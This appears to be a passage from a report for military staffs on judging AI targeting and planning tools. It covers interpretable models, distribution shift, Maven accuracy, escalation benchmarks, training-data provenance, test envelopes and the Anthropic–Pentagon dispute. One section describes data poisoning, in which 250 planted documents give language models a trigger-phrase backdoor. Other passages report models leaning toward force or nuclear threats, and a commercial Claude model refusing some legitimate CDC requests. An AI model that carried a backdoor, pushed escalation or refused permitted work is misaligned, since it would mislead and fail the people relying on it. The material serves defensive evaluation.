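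*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared how well ten models identified people who had had a heart attack, using 442,067 responses to an American health survey. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen person who has had a heart attack a higher score than a randomly chosen person who has not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With all the data, every model scored about 0.89. After the researchers removed two items that tend to follow a heart problem (a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan), every model's score fell by about 0.05, and all ten finished within 0.0045 of each other.

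The interpretable model in the comparison was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features, then adds up the results. It scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8440 for the best model, a large pre-trained network. It took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the network took more than 19 minutes. The choice of data mattered about ten times as much as the choice of model. A military developer could choose data poorly by training a tool on records with a field that analysts fill in only after they have confirmed a command post.

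An interpretable model can still be unfair or inaccurate. With a single threshold, the interpretable model detected 75.4% of women's heart attacks and 89.0% of men's, and a black-box model had almost the same gap. The researchers nearly closed the gap by editing the interpretable model, whose structure showed how sex affected the score through age, general health and smoking. Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, and this can also be done with a black-box model.

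Other results are less favourable to simple models. *XNNTab* (2025) tested a new network designed to be interpretable, which beat the standard interpretable models on nearly all its datasets. It matched XGBoost, a widely used black-box method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, on two datasets and did slightly worse on three. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when the meaning of a feature depends on several others at once, which is one reason for such gaps. A lorry may mean little by day or at a depot, but a good deal outside a house at night beside a new aerial. A score that adds up separate items will miss this unless somebody includes the combination as its own item.

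The choice among simple models matters too. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines ranked first at predicting quantities, and plain linear models ranked near the bottom. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, most methods' results overlapped and no stable ranking emerged. If an army buys a black box because one linear model performed poorly, it has not fairly compared simple models with complex ones.

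Some newer designs keep a complex model but make its last step visible. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that makes each prediction as a weighted average of known examples. Users can see how much each example counted, but the network still determines which examples are treated as similar. The model reached 82.88% accuracy on 55 datasets, within 0.2% of the original network.

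### Images, signals and text

All these results come from tables, but much of what a headquarters feeds into its tools is raw data such as images and radio signals. A single pixel or instant of a signal has no meaning on its own. A points score needs features such as "aerial", and deep networks extract these from raw data far better than hand-written rules do. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that the choice of algorithm affects performance on raw data.

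Rudin proposes changing the network so that it stores parts of training images as prototypes and classifies a new image by how closely its parts resemble them. Given a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the network matches the head, throat and feathers to those of sparrows in its training images and uses the matches to label the bird. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from. For the marked building, an analyst could see that the tool had matched a water pipe to an aerial. But nobody can follow how the network computes the resemblance, and success with birds does not establish that the method works on vehicles under nets.

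A simple model is even harder to find for free text. Rudin's examples include no replacement for a language model that reads a thousand reports and drafts a summary. Anyone could follow a keyword count, but it would not distinguish "the headquarters has moved to the school" from "the headquarters has not moved to the school". For this work, a staff's practical options are to use a model that nobody can follow or to have people read the reports.

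### What people do with a model they can see through

Even where a simple model is as accurate as a complex one, its users may not benefit from seeing how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model.

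The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that used two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights and half saw a black box. A fifth group had no model. Everyone who had a model saw the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model. After ten practice apartments, participants judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

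People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow it more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model did better than those without one, though on average they would have done better still by accepting the model's predictions unchanged.

The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom, ignored bedrooms and predicted $1,516,000, which was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people with a black box. A difference that large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand if transparency had no effect. For the other apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms,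 the two groups' estimates differed from the model's by similar amounts. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices reduced to typical American levels, and found the same pattern.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model. Those who then saw the model's weights were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. The researchers suspected that seeing the weights had distracted people from the odd apartments in the earlier experiments, so in the fourth they warned some of the 800 participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who could see the weights again did worse than those who could not, but the researchers found no significant difference among those who were warned.

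The participants were members of the public guessing prices for a small flat fee, with one kind of model and no lives at risk, so trained analysts might behave differently. The explanation is also tentative, since the researchers did not measure what people looked at. But the result is evidence against the assumption that an analyst who can see a model's workings will notice when they go wrong. Transparency was still useful to the researchers, who designed the traps by reading the weights and seeing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. This would have been much harder with a black box.

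Both findings fit the division of work between the technical adviser and the staff. The adviser should read the model before the operation and look for cases it will get wrong. The analyst at the screen needs a warning when a building is unusual, and should write down a first opinion before seeing the label. Showing the analyst every weight may do harm, especially when the model has many. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and had the largest errors in their own estimates.

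### A rule for choosing

*General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a simple model, adding complexity in steps and measuring the gain from each step. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. An army could write this requirement into its contracts. Which model it should accept then depends on the task, the time available and how serious a mistake would be.

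| Task | Where to start | If there is time to check | If a mistake could kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking cases from records, such as vehicles due for repair | Points score, short tree or additive model | Run a complex model on the same cases and look into disagreements | Keep the simple model unless the complex one clearly prevents more errors in tests |
| Finding objects in images or signals | Complex detector | Have an analyst open the image behind each mark | Put a simple rule and a separate source between the detector and the decision |
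| Summarising reports or drafting plans | Language model | Compare the draft with the original reports | Have an officer read every report on which the decision depends |

A crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile has no time to read even a points score, so any study of the model has to happen before deployment.

The harm an error does depends on how the output is used. Suppose a simple score finds 90 of every 100 command posts and a complex model finds 93, with the same number of false alarms. If the army only sends a drone to look at each marked site, the three extra finds are probably worth having, because a false alarm wastes just one flight. If a marked building goes on a strike list, the staff may prevent more mistakes with the simple score, because they can see that the label rests on vehicles photographed yesterday. The army can test this by giving both tools to its own analysts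 in an exercise and counting the errors they miss.

A combination of the two models is probably best for the marked building. A complex detector finds aerials and vehicles in the images, and the points score adds them up. Under a rule the commander has approved, the staff then puts a building forward for a strike decision only if it has more than four points, the vehicles appear in an image less than two hours old, and a source outside the tool supports the identification. Otherwise, the staff sends a drone. The two-storey building has seven points but fails the other two tests, so the staff sends a drone.

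The rule is easy to follow, but the detector's mistakes carry over into its total. If the detector is right about each of three features 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will be right about all three only 73% of the time. If it labels an ambulance outside a clinic as a military vehicle, the rule adds three points to the clinic's score, and the total will still look correct. The advantage of combining the detector with the rule is that an analyst can check the picture for military vehicles, and should do so before anyone relies on the total.

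## Finding out what the model was trained on

The rule for the marked building uses a detector to find aerials and vehicles, then adds up points for them. The detector learned what aerials look like from pictures that a supplier collected and people labelled, not from a written description, so staff who know what those pictures showed can often predict where it will fail. Some suppliers will not say what training data they used, and the developer of a language model may be unable to give a full account of its data.

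### How examples shape a prediction

The supplier of the original tool, which labels whole buildings, might have started with 20,000 images, of which 1,000 show command posts. At first the network's labels are little better than guesses. The training procedure compares them with the labels that people gave, adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. It searches for the weights that make the average error as small as possible:

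average error = (error on image 1 + error on image 2 + … + error on image 20,000) ÷ 20,000.

Every image counts equally in this sum, so the model tends to do best on the kinds of image the supplier had most of. If only 60 of the command posts are in towns, missing all 60 would add only 0.3 percentage points to the model's average error. Training therefore does little to correct those mistakes, even though they are the ones that matter to a division about to enter a town.

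The labels matter as much as the images. If labellers see only the picture, the model learns what they think a command post looks like. Suppose their labels are right 85% of the time and the model agrees with them 95% of the time. The model is then right about the buildings between 80% and 90% of the time, but the supplier may quote the 95%. Labellers may also use different definitions. One might mark any building with an officer and a radio, while another might mark only the headquarters of a brigade or larger unit. The 82% on the commander's screen refers to whatever mixture of definitions went into the labels.

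A model also needs examples of buildings that are easy to mistake for command posts. If the other 19,000 images show mostly houses and barns with bare roofs, an aerial is enough to separate the two groups, and the model may learn to rely on aerials alone. It will then tend to mark clinics that have ambulance radios as command posts. To prevent this, the supplier needs to include pictures of clinics, schools and fire stations with aerials, labelled as civilian. The total number of images does not show whether the supplier included any.

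The date when data collection stopped matters because armies change their habits. If the newest training image is from June 2024 and the enemy has since moved its staffs into cellars and replaced radio with cable, the model searches even new photographs for signs that are no longer there.

### Distribution shift

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the conditions in which a model learned or passed its tests and those in which people use it. In the simplest kind, only the mix of cases changes. Suppose the tool is wrong about 4% of buildings in open country and 30% of buildings in towns. Its overall error rate is

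(share in open country × 4%) + (share in towns × 30%).

If 95% of the test images come from open country, the overall error rate is 5.3%, which looks respectable. When the division reaches the town and 90% of the buildings are urban, the rate rises to 27.4%, even though the model is no worse at either kind of building than before.

A staff that knows both error rates can do this calculation itself, unless the signs change their meaning, as they would if the enemy gave up radio. None of the old images show how well the model will perform under the new practice. The share of buildings that are command posts may also change, which would affect how likely a marked building is to be one.

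A new sensor or viewing angle can also cause a shift. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described an example in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report by the news site Defense One, an experimental target-recognition program performed well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile with a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. The Air Force then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed the scene from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90% of the time. He blamed the choice of training data.

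These are a general's spoken estimates. Defense One does not report how many images the trial used, how accurate the model was in the easier conditions, or whether its errors were missed missiles or other things marked as missiles. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the trial cannot show how much the angle alone mattered. It shows most clearly that the confidence score did not indicate that the images had become unfamiliar.

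The trial is now old and is weak evidence of how accurate current detectors are. Military Times has since reported figures for Maven, drawn from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Distribution shift may explain part of that drop, but fog also hides objects from a well-trained model. Military Times gives no figure for analysts in the same conditions, and the data predate the war with Iran. Military Times also writes that the 2021 program scored 25% "in real conditions", although Defense One describes a test.

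More varied training data would help, but armed forces find it hard to get. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator cited by Defense One, attributes this kind of failure to having too many images from one sensor or vantage point and too few from others. A maker of driverless cars can send out more cars to film pedestrians, but an army may have plenty of overhead imagery and few pictures of a Russian or Chinese missile launcher from the ground. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic data, which are artificial images generated from real ones. These can show a known launcher from new angles, but they will show how the enemy hides it only if whoever generates them has guessed correctly.

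### What a language model has read

The supplier of a detector can at least count its training images, but the developer of a language model works with far more material, much of which nobody has read. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists the main sources: public datasets, pages copied from the web, licensed material, records of how customers use the developer's products, new text from paid workers and synthetic text. If another company's model wrote the synthetic text, that company's data may also have some influence on the new model.

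Most of the text a model learns from has no labels. Once the model has learned to continue a passage, the developer trains it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies. A contractor may then train it again on military doctrine. A model that recommends a blockade may have drawn on naval histories, newspaper columns, novels and arguments on internet forums, and an officer usually cannot trace the advice to any of them.

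Even if nobody can inspect the data properly, a buyer can put many questions to the finished model and measure which way its answers lean. CSIS and the data company Scale AI did this in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), which gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios, divided equally among escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void. The model must advise it either to accept its neighbour's view that the matter is settled or to send troops into the disputed area. The researchers varied the countries in the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions. The questions have no correct answers, so the benchmark measures a model's tendencies, not its accuracy.

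The models differed most on escalation. When they had to choose between using force and not using it, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were much less likely to escalate. In a later CSIS commentary, *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, two of the researchers put Qwen2's overall escalation rate at almost 45%. The list of options also affected the results. When the researchers added a threat of force as a middle option, Gemini mostly chose that. The 2026 conference version of the benchmark adds DeepSeek V3 to the more escalatory group.

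CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* attributes the differences between models to "likely" differences in training data and fine-tuning, the training that follows the first stage. The benchmark compares finished models, so it cannot separate these causes. Data may not be the whole explanation. In the benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B chose force far more often than Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from the same family, and models in one family usually share much of their training data. An earlier wargame study, summarised by Stanford HAI (2024), suggests that the later stages of training matter. The most escalatory of its five models was the only one whose developer had not trained it on human feedback, but five models are too few to show that this was the reason.

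All seven models in the 2025 benchmark are now old. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 151 new scenarios. They asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. The CSIS commentary, published in May, before the paper, put DeepSeek's rate above 10%, but the paper does not support that figure.

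The nuclear benchmark also shows that the advice can be unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and for three models the rate rose when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. A staff that asks a planning tool a question once therefore sees only one of several answers the tool might have given. The technical adviser can ask the same question several times, change the countries and the wording, and tell the commander whether the recommendation changes. The adviser should repeat these tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

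### Planted training data

Gaps in training data are usually accidental, but someone who wants a model to misbehave can also corrupt the data deliberately, which is called data poisoning. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular phrase. Language models are vulnerable to poisoning because their developers collect text from public websites, where anyone can publish.

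Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this by training 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). As few as 250 malicious documents created a backdoor at every size, while 100 did not do so reliably. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) notes that the largest models had over 20 times more training data than the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

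The backdoor in the study was harmless. It made the models produce gibberish after the phrase but otherwise left their behaviour normal. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same number would be enough for larger models or for more dangerous behaviour, which earlier research had found harder to produce. The study covered only language models, so it does not show how many planted photographs would corrupt a detector.

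Even so, a supplier can no longer assume that a few bad documents will have no effect because the collection is very large. Spot checks offer little protection, because an inspector who read one document in every 10,000, chosen at random, would have about a 2.5% chance of reading any of the 250, and might not recognise it as malicious. Ordinary tests are also unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the phrase appears in its input. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data. A buyer therefore has good reason to ask which sources the supplier used and who could have changed them.

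### Documents a buyer can ask for

**Provenance** is the record of where a piece of data came from, when it was collected and who has changed it. Suppliers can include it, along with other facts about a model, in several kinds of document.

| Document | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet, which describes a set of data | Who collected the data, where, when and why, how people labelled it, and its known gaps | Gaps that its authors did not notice, and how well any model learned from the data |
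| Model card, which describes a finished model | Intended uses, test results and known weaknesses | Often most of the detail about training data |
| Data lineage record, which follows data through each stage of processing | The source of each batch, and who filtered, altered or relabelled it | Whether the original labels were right, and what nobody collected |
| Bill of materials, which lists the parts of a system | The base model, datasets and software, with their suppliers and versions | What is inside each part |

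Each document can reveal a problem that the others do not. The model card for the building tool might report a 90% hit rate, while the datasheet shows that only 60 of the 1,000 command posts were in towns. The lineage record might show that a contractor removed blurred images before training, which would leave the model with little training on the poor images that drones often send back. The adviser might learn from the bill of materials that a second tool, which seemed to confirm the label, uses the same base model and could share its mistakes.

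The supplier usually writes all four documents, so they are only as reliable as its records and honesty. A buyer can check some of the claims. If the datasheet lists 60 images of command posts in towns, the buyer can ask to see them and find out whether they show 60 different buildings or one building photographed 60 times.

### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models on how many of 100 items of information they make public. Twenty of these items concern training data, including the five largest sources of each kind of data, the instructions given to paid workers, the mix of languages and subjects, and whether any outside party has direct access to the data. A buyer could use these twenty items as a questionnaire.

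Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, published in December, reports an average score of 41 out of 100 for thirteen companies, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that fall reflects stricter standards for several items. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024. As in the two earlier editions, training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

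IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, whose model Maven has used, was in a middle group with Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Without that information, a buyer cannot tell whether a model did well on a test because it is capable or because it had already seen the questions.

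In 2023 OpenAI withheld all information about how it built the dataset for GPT-4, IEEE Spectrum reported. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford University (2025). Meta releases the weights of its Llama models, and DeepSeek and Alibaba release theirs, but a buyer who can run a model still does not know what it was trained on.

The index measures what companies tell the public, but a defence ministry may get more under contract. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high as other companies on data, computing and the other resources used to build a model. This may be because their customers ask for such information, in which case a large military buyer should be able to get it too.

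### Secrecy and cleared evaluators

Suppliers have good reasons to keep their training data secret. A competitor could copy a well-chosen dataset, and a list of sources may invite lawsuits. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one case over its training data. In military systems, training images may reveal what a satellite can detect or which sites an army has been watching. An enemy that learned the training data included few command posts in towns could move its headquarters there, and one that knew the developer's sources would have a better idea of where to plant false material.

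A commander about to attack a town needs to know that the tool was trained on few images of command posts in towns. The commander can act on that fact without seeing any of the images or learning which satellite took them, so a supplier can disclose far less than its full dataset and still tell the headquarters what it needs.

One way to find out what a model was trained on is to have an evaluator with a security clearance inspect the data on the supplier's premises, after promising to protect the supplier's trade secrets. The evaluator's report to the headquarters might fit on a page, giving the number of examples from towns, the definition the labellers used, the date of the newest image and the most serious gaps. With 20,000 images, one person could look at every command post in a few days. With a language model's training text, the evaluator could only search for particular sources and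 check the lineage records.

An evaluator paid by the supplier may be reluctant to write a damaging report. Even an independent one can't foresee every place where an army will use the tool, and the findings may no longer apply after the next update. The headquarters would also have to trust an inspection it can't repeat, so the evaluator should at least record which files they opened and what they were not allowed to see.

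Testing the finished model is another partial answer. The CSIS commentary recommends that the United States and China test military AI for escalation bias and other faults before using it, and notes that they could agree to this without sharing model weights, source code or classified data. Such tests can reveal a bias whatever its cause, but they may miss a backdoor or a gap that the testers did not think of. A buyer should ask for both the tests and the inspection if both are available.

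The buyer has the most influence before signing the contract. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It proposes a certification process that would let the military and Congress review design choices before the government awards a contract.

### Questions for the supplier

A supplier who admits to not knowing something still helps, because the adviser can then test that point on local images. The poor answers below sound reassuring but give the adviser nothing to check.

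| Question | A poor answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| How many of your examples resemble the place where we will use this? | "We trained it on millions of images." | The total does not show how many came from towns. |
| Who labelled the data, by what definition, and how often did they disagree? | "Experts labelled everything." | Experts may have used different definitions, or had only the picture to go on. |
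| Which civilian buildings that look like targets did you include? | "The model can tell the difference." | This is a claim about performance, with no examples behind it. |
| When did you stop collecting data? | "We update the software every month." | New software may still rest on old images. |
| Whose models and datasets did you build on? | "That information is proprietary." | The supplier could still show it to a cleared evaluator. |
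| Who could have added or changed training data? | "The dataset is too big for a few bad files to matter." | In the 2025 experiments, 250 documents were enough at every size tested. |

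## Establishing where the model works and what it is not allowed to do

In the invented case, only 60 of the 1,000 command posts in the tool's training images were in towns, so the staff can expect mistakes there. Somebody has to test the tool on town buildings that were not in the training data to find out how many mistakes it makes. People set other limits, which may have nothing to do with accuracy. A supplier can forbid a use in its contract or train a model to refuse it, and a government can ban the supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026. None of these limits appears beside the label on the screen, so a headquarters has to establish them before an operation.

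### Testing condition by condition

The **operating envelope** of a tool is the set of conditions under which people have tested it and shown that it works. To set one, testers list the conditions likely to affect the result, such as terrain, light, weather and the type of camera. They decide what error rates they will accept, then collect cases whose true answers they know from another source. They run the tool on these cases and count its errors separately for each condition. The envelope contains the conditions in which the tool's error rates were acceptable. A condition that nobody tested lies outside it, even if the tool would do well there.

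Test results for the command-post tool might look like this:

| Condition | Command posts found | Civilian buildings marked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Open country, daylight | 380 of 400 (95%) | 40 of 2,000 (2%) |
| Town, daylight | 56 of 70 (80%) | 36 of 300 (12%) |
| Town, night, infrared camera | 12 of 24 (50%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Town, snow or smoke | 2 of 6 (33%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| All conditions | 450 of 500 (90%) | 86 of 2,360 (3.6%) |

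The supplier could truthfully advertise a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate below 4%, but both figures come mainly from open country in daylight. In towns at night, the tool missed half the command posts and marked one civilian building in five. An army that uses the tool only to decide where to send drones might accept a hit rate as low as 70% and a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. By that standard, the envelope covers open country and towns in daylight but not towns at night.

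This matters for the two-storey building. The tool marked it in the evening, when the newest image was nineteen hours old. If the label appeared at eight o'clock, the camera took that image at one in the morning, so the 82% came from a condition in which the tool had failed its test.

### Published results for Maven

The public accuracy figures for Maven also vary with conditions. They concern its automatic target recognition, which CSIS treats as a separate line of work from the Maven Smart System that commanders see. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that a week into its first combat trials in the Middle East, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy.

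In the 2024 Bloomberg figures, soldiers scored 84% and Maven about 60%. According to Nordot, a news site, those figures were specifically about tanks, and Maven's low of about 30% came in snow. The 80% and 60% results involve different objects and kinds of imagery, so the drop does not show that Maven got worse. Neither account gives the number of images or separates missed targets from false alarms.

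The snow result also shows that an average can hide poor performance in one condition. If a tenth of the images showed snow and Maven was right about 30% of those, it would average 60% by being right about 63% of the rest, so the snow images would lower its score by only three points. An army about to fight in snow needs to run new tests in snow rather than rely on these old figures.

### How many trials are enough

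In the invented table, the tool's best false-alarm rate is in snow or smoke, where it marked none of ten civilian buildings. Ten trials are too few to support that impression. If a tool's true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

When a tool makes no errors in n test cases, testers can calculate an upper limit on its error rate p by setting the chance of such a result, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5%, the conventional cutoff for "very unlikely". This limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the **rule of three**. Testers then say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the limit, meaning that a tool with a higher rate would pass the same test less than 5% of the time.

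For the ten buildings in snow or smoke, the rule gives an upper limit of 30% on the error rate (the exact answer is 26%). The tool may therefore be worse in these conditions than in towns by day, where it wrongly marked 12%. Thirty error-free trials show only that the error rate is below about 10%. A tool that is wrong one time in twenty has about a 21% chance of making no errors in thirty trials. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers need 300 error-free trials, and a single error among them raises the limit to about 1.6%.

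The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred frames from one drone flight may show the same ten buildings thirty times, and so count for little more than ten trials. The limit also applies only to the conditions the testers sampled. Three hundred error-free trials in summer do not show how well the model works in snow, or against an enemy that has since moved its headquarters underground.

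Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Three kinds of terrain, three of light, three of weather and two cameras make 54 combinations, and 300 trials of each would require 16,200 cases with known answers. An army will seldom have that many pictures of enemy command posts. It can either test the tool in the conditions it expects to fight in and forbid its use in others, or accept a weaker guarantee and require more evidence from other sources.

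### Testing the analyst and the tool together

CSET recommends judging the people and the machine as a single system, within a given context. In the invented test, the tool wrongly marked 36 of 300 civilian buildings in towns by day. Analysts with five minutes for each mark might reject 30 of them, leaving six errors, or 2% of the buildings. With twenty seconds each, they might reject nine, leaving 27 errors, or 9%. Analysts will also reject some correct marks. If they reject six of the 56 command posts the tool found, the team finds 50 out of 70, and the hit rate falls from 80% to 71%.

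The commander therefore can't learn from the tool's own scores how often a mistake will get past the analyst. The Maven figures don't show this either, because they compare soldiers with software and do not cover soldiers using the software. To measure the analysts and the tool as a team, testers should use the analysts who will do the work and give them the screen, the number of marks and the hours they would have in an operation. If the team passes only when analysts have five minutes per mark, that time is part of the operating envelope.

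Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A headquarters can test this in an exercise by having the adviser insert some marks known to be false and count how many the analysts approve at the pace the commander intends to set.

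### What an update does to earlier results

A test result applies only to the version of the tool that was tested. Suppose a new version of the command-post tool finds 392 of the 400 command posts in open country, up from 380, but only 49 of the 70 in towns by day, down from 56. If results in the other conditions stay the same, the overall hit rate rises from 90% to 91%. The supplier can call this an improvement, but the new version is worse for a division looking for command posts in a town by day.

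The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, records that a deployed Claude model does not change on its own. Anthropic updates it differently from most software, by training a new model that completely replaces the old one. The Pentagon and the companies that host the model then test the replacement with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

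A headquarters can do something similar on a small scale. It keeps a set of local cases with known answers, runs each new version on them and looks closely at any case where the new and old versions disagree. The supplier should not receive these cases, because a model trained on them would pass without having improved. The adviser also has to repeat the tests if the camera changes or if the score at which the tool marks a building changes, even if the model stays the same.

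### Limits that people impose

The court order also describes several ways a supplier can restrict a model. These restrictions work differently, and a headquarters would notice them at different times.

| Limit | How it works | What happened with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Users promise not to use the model for certain purposes | Anthropic barred military users from lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but could not see how they used the model or block a use |
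| Trained refusal | The developer trains the model to decline some requests | In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix |
| Access control | Separate software monitors requests and may step in | The commercial version had this, while the government version only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see |
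| Contract term | An agreement settles who may use the model and for what | The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes |

Only a trained refusal or an access control can stop a request when an officer makes it, so a staff could break a usage policy without noticing unless somebody had read the contract.

A restriction may also reflect how reliable the model is. Anthropic's policy covers applications for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready". If a supplier bars a use because the model did badly in the supplier's own tests, removing the restriction permits the use but does not improve the model's performance. The adviser should therefore ask why each restriction exists and, if the reason is poor performance, ask for the test results.

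### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it received a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its two restrictions on military use applied throughout. That autumn, the Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

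On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without them. Amodei refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. By then the war with Iran had begun. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites people familiar with the operations who said Claude was among the tools that flagged possible targets in the war.

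The Pentagon mainly argued that a private company should not control what the armed forces can do. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He also said the company wanted a role in approving operations. By his account, its leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, makes the case without alleging sabotage. It argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty by keeping control over lawful military uses of an essential tool.

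Anthropic replied that its limits reflected what it knew about the model. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In court, the company gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model or see what the military asks it, and the government did not rebut this. Amodei also confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the one operation in which an executive had reportedly questioned Claude's use.

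The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its claim about access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The law at issue in her court concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she found no sign that Anthropic was an adversary. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose a different vendor.

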